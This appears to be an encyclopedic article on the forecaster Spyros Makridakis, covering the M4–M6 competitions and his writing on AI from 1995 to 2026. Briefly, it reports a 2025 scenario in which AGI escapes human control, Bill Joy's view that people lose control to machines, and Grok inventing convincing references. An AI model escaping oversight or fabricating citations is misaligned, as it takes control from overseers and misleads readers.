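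M4 supported some of the older findings. *The M4 Competition* (2018), the first report on the results by Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, reported that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The six entries that used only machine learning all lost to the benchmark, and only one beat Naive 2. M4 therefore qualified the earlier verdict on complexity but did not overturn it. Complex methods still did badly when fitted to one short series at a time, but those that learned across series could clearly beat simple ones.

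The top two entries also had prediction intervals of about the right width, whereas most forecasting methods make them too narrow. This weakens the claim Makridakis had made with Taleb that forecasters cannot measure uncertainty reliably, but only for ordinary business and economic data. Being right in about 95% of cases is little evidence of being able to predict the risk of rare disasters.

Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, report two complaints from practitioners about the data. Only 5% of the series were weekly, daily or hourly, although many businesses forecast at those intervals. Entrants also received only the numbers, without related information such as prices or promotions. The organisers accepted both points and designed M5 to address them.

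### M5: the hybrids lose

M5 ran from March to June 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, and offered $100,000 in prizes. Walmart supplied about 42,000 linked series of daily sales in California, Texas and Wisconsin, from single products in single stores up to whole states. Entrants also received prices, promotions and the dates of events such as the Super Bowl. Most of the series included days with no sales, and the earlier competitions had avoided such series.

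Just before M5 began, Makridakis wrote in his account for the International Institute of Forecasters that he expected it to "prove the success" of hybrids like Smyl's. Instead, machine learning methods with no statistical component took the top places. YeonJun In won the accuracy challenge with an error 22% lower than that of the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. Russ Wolfinger and David Lander won the uncertainty challenge.

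In's entry averaged many models built from gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by simple questions, such as whether the day is a Saturday or the price is below $3, and gives a forecast for each group. Boosting adds a second tree that predicts the errors of the first, then a third that predicts the remaining errors, and so on for hundreds of trees. The method suits retail data because it can easily use prices and events and learn from thousands of similar products together.

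Makridakis could have anticipated this. Boosted trees had already done very well in the Kaggle contests that Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed, four of which involved retail sales, and both researchers complained that academic forecasters had largely ignored those results. But Makridakis was right that methods which learn across series would continue to become more successful, and the three best entries were all combinations.

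Simple methods also did better than the list of winners suggests. Only about 7.5% of the teams in the accuracy challenge beat the exponential smoothing benchmark. The advice Makridakis had been giving since 1979 was still reasonable for a company without a very skilled data scientist.

### M6: do better forecasts make money?

The earlier competitions had measured accuracy without testing whether accurate forecasts lead to better decisions. M6 tested both, as *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) explains. After a trial round in February 2022, teams competed for $300,000 by submitting forecasts and investments every four weeks for 12 rounds. The submissions covered 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares. The outcomes had not yet happened when teams submitted, so nobody could have seen them.

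For each asset, teams gave the probability that its return would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on. The organisers scored these with the ranked probability score, for which lower is better:

$$\mathrm{RPS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{j} q_k - \sum_{k=1}^{j} f_k\right)^2$$

Here $f_k$ is the forecast probability for group $k$, and $q_k$ is 1 for the group in which the asset finished and 0 for the others. A team that knows nothing can give every group a probability of 20%, and will then score 0.24 when an asset finishes in the top or bottom fifth, 0.12 in the groups next to those and 0.08 in the middle, for an average of 0.16. A team that is certain an asset will finish in the top fifth scores 0.8 if the asset finishes in the bottom fifth.

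This uninformed forecast was the benchmark, and only 38 of the 163 teams that entered from the start beat it. In the investment contest, which scored teams on returns divided by volatility, 47 teams beat an equal holding of all 100 assets. Only 11 teams beat both benchmarks, and none beat the forecasting benchmark by more than 2.2%. Even the 38 teams that beat the forecasting benchmark were overconfident, because outcomes they rated as very likely happened much less often than they had predicted. The economist Filip Staněk placed fourth in forecasting and sixth in investment, and won the combined contest.

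Accuracy and investment performance were almost unrelated across the teams, with a correlation of 0.04. This does not prove that good forecasts are useless to investors, because many teams did not base their investments on their own forecasts, and the differences in accuracy among the better teams were tiny. Only 26 of the 163 teams made a new submission in every round, and 39 submitted just once.

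Makridakis and colleagues concluded that the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that nobody can consistently beat the market using available information, was true for most teams but not for the best. They admitted that one year was too short to separate skill from luck. Staněk later analysed the investment results and found no good evidence that the top scores exceeded what chance would produce among so many teams. His reading is more convincing, and it fits what Makridakis and Hogarth had said about fund managers in 1981.

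### After M6

Makridakis's CV, dated 2025, lists no competition after M6, but he has continued to revise his view of machine learning. In 2023 he and five colleagues returned to the M3 data with newer neural networks trained across many series. Averages of these networks beat most of the statistical methods, especially on monthly data and at long horizons, which largely overturned the 2018 result. However, they needed far more computing time than the statistical methods.

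Cawood and van Zyl report that N-BEATS, a later neural network, was 3% more accurate than Smyl's method on the M4 data, but its developers had an easier test than Smyl because they worked after the M4 results were public. Tjøstheim (2025), in *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting*, reviews all six competitions and finds that machine learning has improved and is now superior in some areas. He considers it less developed for some harder problems, such as forecasting several related series whose averages drift.

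The newest models, such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, both released in 2024, take cross-learning further. They are large networks trained on huge collections of series, so users can apply them to new data without further training. The old M Competition data are a poor test of such models because they have been public for years and may be in the models' training data. A live contest like M6 would avoid this problem.

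Makridakis co-wrote *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a long review with about 80 authors. Its introduction recommends keeping the simple methods of exponential smoothing and ARIMA in use.

### Late honours

The International Hellenic University gave Makridakis an honorary doctorate in 2012. In 2023 he was on the data company Clarivate's list of Highly Cited Researchers, along with 6,848 others from 67 countries and regions. The University of Nicosia's *Professor Spyros Makridakis among the most Highly Cited Researchers in the world* explains that those listed must have written several papers in the past decade that ranked in the top 1% by citations for their field and year. He therefore earned his place with work published when he was over 70, rather than with his famous papers of 1979 and 1982.

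## Writing on artificial intelligence, 1995 to 2026

Makridakis's interest in artificial intelligence grew out of his long-range business forecasts. He had told managers that they could plan around long-term trends even though they could not predict when recessions would come. In *Management in the 21st Century* (1989), he compared the Industrial Revolution with the spread of computers to predict what firms and managers would be like in the next century. In two 1995 papers, he used the same comparison to give rough dates for new technologies.

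### Forecasting by analogy

The INSEAD working paper *Forecasting: Its Role and Value for Planning and Strategy* explains what Makridakis thought was wrong with ordinary business forecasts. In 1984 IBM's chairman, John Opel, predicted that the company's sales would double from $50 billion to $100 billion by 1990. This was slightly less than its past growth implied, and IBM hired more than 100,000 people to prepare. But sales in 1994 were only $64 billion, and the company had lost more than $13 billion in four years. Makridakis compared relying on Opel's forecast to trusting a statistical model because it fits past data well.

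Makridakis thought very long trends were safer to project, but they are easy to confuse with long cycles. Copper prices, adjusted for inflation, fell steeply over one 28-month period, showed no trend over 14 years and rose over 43 years, but had fallen since 1800. He trusted the longest record and forecast a price of $2.48 a kilo in 2000 and $2.40 in 2005, in 1994 dollars, with a range of $1.37 to $4.22 for 2005. The actual prices were about $1.60 and $2.80, so both forecasts were reasonable. By 2006, however, copper cost about $5.

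New technologies have no long record to project, so he used analogies for them. He matched events in the industrial revolution with similar ones in what he called the information revolution. The table shows four of his pairs and the number of years between the events in each.

| Industrial revolution | Information revolution | Years between |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's steam engine, 1712 | ENIAC, an early electronic computer, 1946 | 234 |
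| Watt's improved steam engine, 1784 | IBM's business computers, 1950s | about 170 |
| Electricity in a third of homes, 1919 | Personal computers in a third of homes, 1993 | 74 |
| Widespread electrical appliances, 1950s | Widespread use of computers and communications, "200?" | about 50 |

The gap shrinks with each pair, so computers were spreading faster than steam and electricity had. But the pairs do not show how quickly the gap would keep shrinking, and someone else might have chosen different pairs, so the dates were a matter of judgement.

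The comparison did give Makridakis a good argument for patience. In the early 1990s, many people were complaining that computers had not made office workers more productive. He replied that electricity had taken more than 90 years to produce large productivity gains for firms. He observed that people underestimate a technology when it first appears, and that its promoters exaggerate once it starts to spread. One of his examples of exaggeration was AI, whose promoters had predicted that computers would speak natural languages by then.

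### How the forecasts for 2015 turned out

Makridakis (1995) predicted in the *Futures* article *The Forthcoming Information Revolution* that by about 2015 the information revolution would be as far advanced as the industrial revolution was in 1995. People would shop, work, learn and entertain themselves through computer networks, buying from anywhere in the world. Firms would have fewer layers of management and face global competition.

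He checked these forecasts in a sequel for the same journal, *The forthcoming Artificial Intelligence (AI) revolution* (2017). He had correctly predicted that people would use a single computer for video calls, television, music, shopping, banking, medical advice and news, and that wireless connections would let them do so from anywhere. He had not foreseen smartphones, search engines, social networks or free cloud storage. He also counted the Internet as a miss, although he had named it in the 1995 article as a way to buy goods from around the world. He had not foreseen how important it would become.

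Elsewhere he judged his predictions too leniently. He counted as correct his prediction that by 2015 there would be "little need for people to do repetitive manual or mental tasks". Yet the same article cites a 2016 McKinsey study estimating that machines could take over 78% of predictable physical work and 69% of data processing, so people were evidently still doing a lot of both. As evidence of telework, he reported that 37% of American employees worked from home at least part of the time. The figure matches a 2015 Gallup poll that counted anyone who had ever done so. The 1995 working paper had also predicted widespread use of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The 2017 version of the table replaces them with "big data", without comment.

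Makridakis chose which of his 1995 predictions to check and judged them himself, and many were too vague to score. In the M Competitions, by contrast, the organisers scored every forecast with stated measures and compared it with simple benchmarks. His list of online services was impressive for its time, but it supports forecasting by analogy much less strongly than the competitions support exponential smoothing.

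### AI as a third revolution

In his 2017 article, Makridakis extended the analogy between the industrial and digital revolutions to AI. Steam and electricity had replaced or assisted routine manual work, computers had done the same for standardised mental work, and AI could do so for practically all mental work. He expected computer translation and self-driving cars to be in widespread use in the 2020s, and machines to reach human intelligence in the 2030s. He also expected the AI revolution to be in full force by 2037, with effects probably greater than those of the industrial and digital revolutions combined.

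That is still a bolder claim than most experts would make. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, experts thought AI would most likely be about as important as electricity, though they had raised the probability that it would be comparable to agriculture.

Makridakis supported his timing with surveys of AI researchers. In one, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2040. Another covered 60 people attending a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across many kinds of mental work. Of these, 43% expected AGI before 2030, though people at such a conference were probably more optimistic than researchers in general.

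#### Firms

To show how business was changing, Makridakis compared Apple, Google, Amazon and Facebook with four traditional companies: Berkshire Hathaway, Johnson & Johnson, Walmart and Toyota. The digital firms together had 458,000 employees and a market value of $1.9 trillion, compared with three million employees and $1.1 trillion for the traditional companies. He wrote that Facebook's revenue per employee was more than ten times Johnson & Johnson's, but the true ratio was about two to one. He had apparently used Johnson & Johnson's profit of $15.4 billion instead of its revenue of about $70 billion.

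Makridakis attributed the digital firms' success to innovation, effective use of the Internet, talented staff and acquisitions, and did not expect algorithms to take over any of these within 20 years. He also doubted that AI tools would give a firm a lasting advantage. If a program could predict exactly what customers wanted, competitors would soon copy or buy it, and every firm would need it just to stay in business. He had made a similar point in 1995 about the personal computer boom. Almost every manufacturer had predicted the boom and expanded to meet the demand, which led to overcapacity and price wars.

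#### Jobs and inequality

Makridakis thought past technological revolutions had created more jobs than they destroyed, though he acknowledged that the transition could be difficult. He reported that critics worried mainly about speed, because the industrial revolution had taken two centuries to have its full effect and AI might take only a decade, leaving workers little time to retrain. Self-driving vehicles alone threatened the jobs of 3.5 million unionised truck drivers in the United States. He expected new work in jobs that need creativity or social skills, and in personal services for people with high incomes, such as coaching and diet advice.

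Makridakis was more worried about developing countries, because a company has no reason to move its factories to low-wage countries if robots can do the work as cheaply. Within rich countries, AI might remove jobs in the middle of the pay scale while adding them at the top and bottom. He wrote that governments should reduce the resulting inequality through a guaranteed minimum income or higher taxes on great wealth and inheritance.

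#### Dangers

Makridakis thought an AI catastrophe might be extremely unlikely, but that the possible damage was too great to ignore. He believed progress could not be stopped, so the only rational course was to identify the risks and prepare for them. He found it reassuring that people understood the dangers well and had "plenty of time to debate the issues". This is hard to reconcile with his own forecast that machines could reach human intelligence in as little as 13 years.

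### Four scenarios in *Foresight*

Makridakis wrote about AI for working forecasters in *Foresight*, a journal of the International Institute of Forecasters. He announced *Forecasting the Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2017) as the first of four articles, but the series grew to five. The series included the four scenarios from the *Futures* article, each named after the people who believed in it.

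The optimists follow Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who predicted that computers would reach human intelligence around 2029. They expect genetics to slow or reverse ageing, nanotechnology to produce almost any object cheaply, and robots to do all necessary work. People would connect their brains to computer networks and work only when they wanted to. Kurzweil predicted that by 2045 there would be no clear distinction between human and machine, a change he calls the Singularity.

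The pessimists include the computer scientist Bill Joy and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Joy argues that as problems become more complex, people will let machines make the important decisions because machines make them better. Eventually, he argues, people will depend on the machines too much to take control back, even if the machines are not hostile. Harari adds that algorithms without consciousness may come to know people better than people know themselves.

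The pragmatists believe that people can control AI through open research and regulation, and in the worst case through a chip that disables a dangerous machine. Makridakis included in this group Sam Altman of OpenAI and the journalist John Markoff, who distinguished between duplicating human intelligence and augmenting it. Their favourite example was chess, in which a person working with a laptop could beat both the best human and the best computer. They argued that if research concentrated on such partnerships, people could stay ahead of machines or at least keep up with them. Since then, chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little.

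The doubters follow the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that nobody can reduce human expertise to formal rules. Dreyfus often cited the failed predictions of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Makridakis answered that IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the champion in 1997, 21 years late. The delay was actually 29 years, so Dreyfus had a better case about timing than Makridakis allowed. But Makridakis was right that machines that learn from examples had weakened the argument about formal rules.

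Makridakis was closest to the pragmatists, since he wanted people to use AI to augment their own abilities. He was also partly a doubter, and when discussing business he agreed with the writer Nick Jankel that computers would probably never create disruptive innovations, because real creativity means breaking rules.

*Forecasting the Impact of Artificial Intelligence, Part 3 of 4* (2018) dealt with firms and employment, the effects on rich and poor countries, and which companies would lead AI in 20 years. *Commentary on Spyros Makridakis's article "Forecasting the Impact of Artificial Intelligence"* (Davies, 2019) compared the main predictions of the series, which relied heavily on Makridakis's own judgement, with forecasts from TechCast's expert panels. The comparison covered jobs, intelligence augmentation and blockchain, the shared record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin. According to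 the commentary's abstract, the future will be a mix of benefits and liabilities rather than a utopia.

### A paper drafted by Grok

Makridakis wrote his next sequel, *The Forthcoming AGI Revolution* (2025), with Maria Michailidis, a colleague at the University of Nicosia. They report using Grok 3, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to write the first draft. They gave it a title, an outline and the 1995 and 2017 articles, and it produced 2,000 words with references. They then revised and expanded the draft to nearly 7,000 words in about a month, which was faster than Makridakis had worked in 2017.

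Grok often invented convincing references, especially for 2024 and 2025, and checking them took a lot of time. The two authors still felt that it had done more than a tool would. They wrote that they had chosen to list it as a co-author, although they knew that publishers generally refuse to allow this because an AI cannot take responsibility for a paper. The preprint, posted in August 2025, names only the two of them on its title page.

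The paper presents four new scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian Synergy | AGI augments human abilities, and access is widespread | 70% together with Regulated Progress |
| Regulated Progress | AGI develops under strict international oversight | 70% together with Utopian Synergy |
| AGI Dominance | Competition leads developers to neglect safety, and AGI escapes human control | 20% |
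| Developmental Stagnation | Technical problems or regulation stop progress towards AGI | 10% |

Makridakis and Michailidis give reasons for this ranking but no calculation, so the percentages are best read as rough opinions. In the dominance scenario, AGI automates 70% of the world's jobs by 2040 and displaces a billion workers, but 70% of the world's workforce of about 3.5 billion would be nearly 2.5 billion. The paper also describes AGI as already running factories and managing city traffic, while listing common-sense reasoning among the problems that researchers must still solve to build it. Given how Grok handled references, any number in the paper is worth checking before use.

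Makridakis and Michailidis mainly propose a global AGI Safety Council, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would enforce safety standards, monitor how companies and governments use AGI, and help poorer countries obtain it. They also want governments to subsidise access for small firms and developing countries, support open-source models, retrain workers and tax the profits from AGI. They do not explain how the council would compel the United States and China to cooperate, although they consider the race between the two a major danger. Open-source models would also make the council's work harder, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

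The paper reviews the earlier forecasts again. It says the 2017 article underestimated the rise of language models and neglected public resistance to automation and rivalry between countries. These are fair criticisms. Its further criticism, that the article overlooked the concentration of wealth, is hard to understand because Makridakis had discussed inequality at length.

So far, Makridakis's dates look too early for driving and too late for reasoning. Computer translation came into widespread use on time. The 2025 paper predicted 2026 for cars that can drive themselves anywhere, but driverless taxis still operate only in limited areas. It predicted robust reasoning for 2028, but in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Their proof is written in Lean,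 a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof also counts against his doubts about machine creativity. His date for human-level machines, the 2030s, may be late too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

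### Partner or peril: the 2026 exchange

Makridakis returned to *Foresight* in 2026 with *Forecasting the Impact of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, an essay on what the "imminent arrival" of AGI means for managers and forecasters. He reviewed his 2017–18 forecasts, then set out two possible futures, with AGI as the "greatest partner" or the "greatest peril". The International Institute of Forecasters (2026) described the review as honest and self-critical in its June newsletter. The next issue of *Foresight* carried six commentaries, but only the newsletter's one-sentence summaries of them are public.

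Robert Fildes, who had helped Makridakis found the institute, discussed barriers that could slow the spread of AGI and argued that there were more than two scenarios. Makridakis's own work supports both points. He had shown in 1995 how long factories took to benefit from electricity, and he had offered four scenarios in 2017 and again in 2025. Reducing the four to two made the choice more vivid but left out the middle cases, such as useful AGI that spreads slowly.

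Mostafa Bakr raised a related economic problem, that the path of AGI may depend on how well economies can absorb increasingly automated production. Automation can increase output, but firms still need customers with enough income to buy it. Makridakis had touched on this in 2017, citing Milton Friedman's view that human wants are infinite and that entrepreneurs will always find ways to satisfy them if people have enough buying power.

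Davis Wu argued that society should use the AI agents already available instead of waiting for AGI. He expanded on this in a separate article about demand planning, in which agents under human supervision would update a company's plans whenever conditions changed. Companies can test this approach now, and it is close to the augmentation Makridakis recommended in 2017.

Nikolaos Kourentzes responded to Makridakis and Fildes on how AI and AGI will change economies and societies. Azul Garza and Renée Rosillo asked forecasters to question whose data counts in their models and whose future matters, and to examine the institutions that shape technology. This goes further than Makridakis's proposals on access, since a country can have cheap access to AGI but no say in how companies build it. Sevvandi Kandanaarachchi considered AGI in relation to Kurzweil's Singularity, which the 2025 paper had dated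 to 2040, five years before Kurzweil's date.

Makridakis replied to the commentators in the last issue of 2026. According to the public summary in *Foresight* (2026), he reaffirmed his call to steer AGI responsibly. The summary does not include his answers to Fildes or any of the others.
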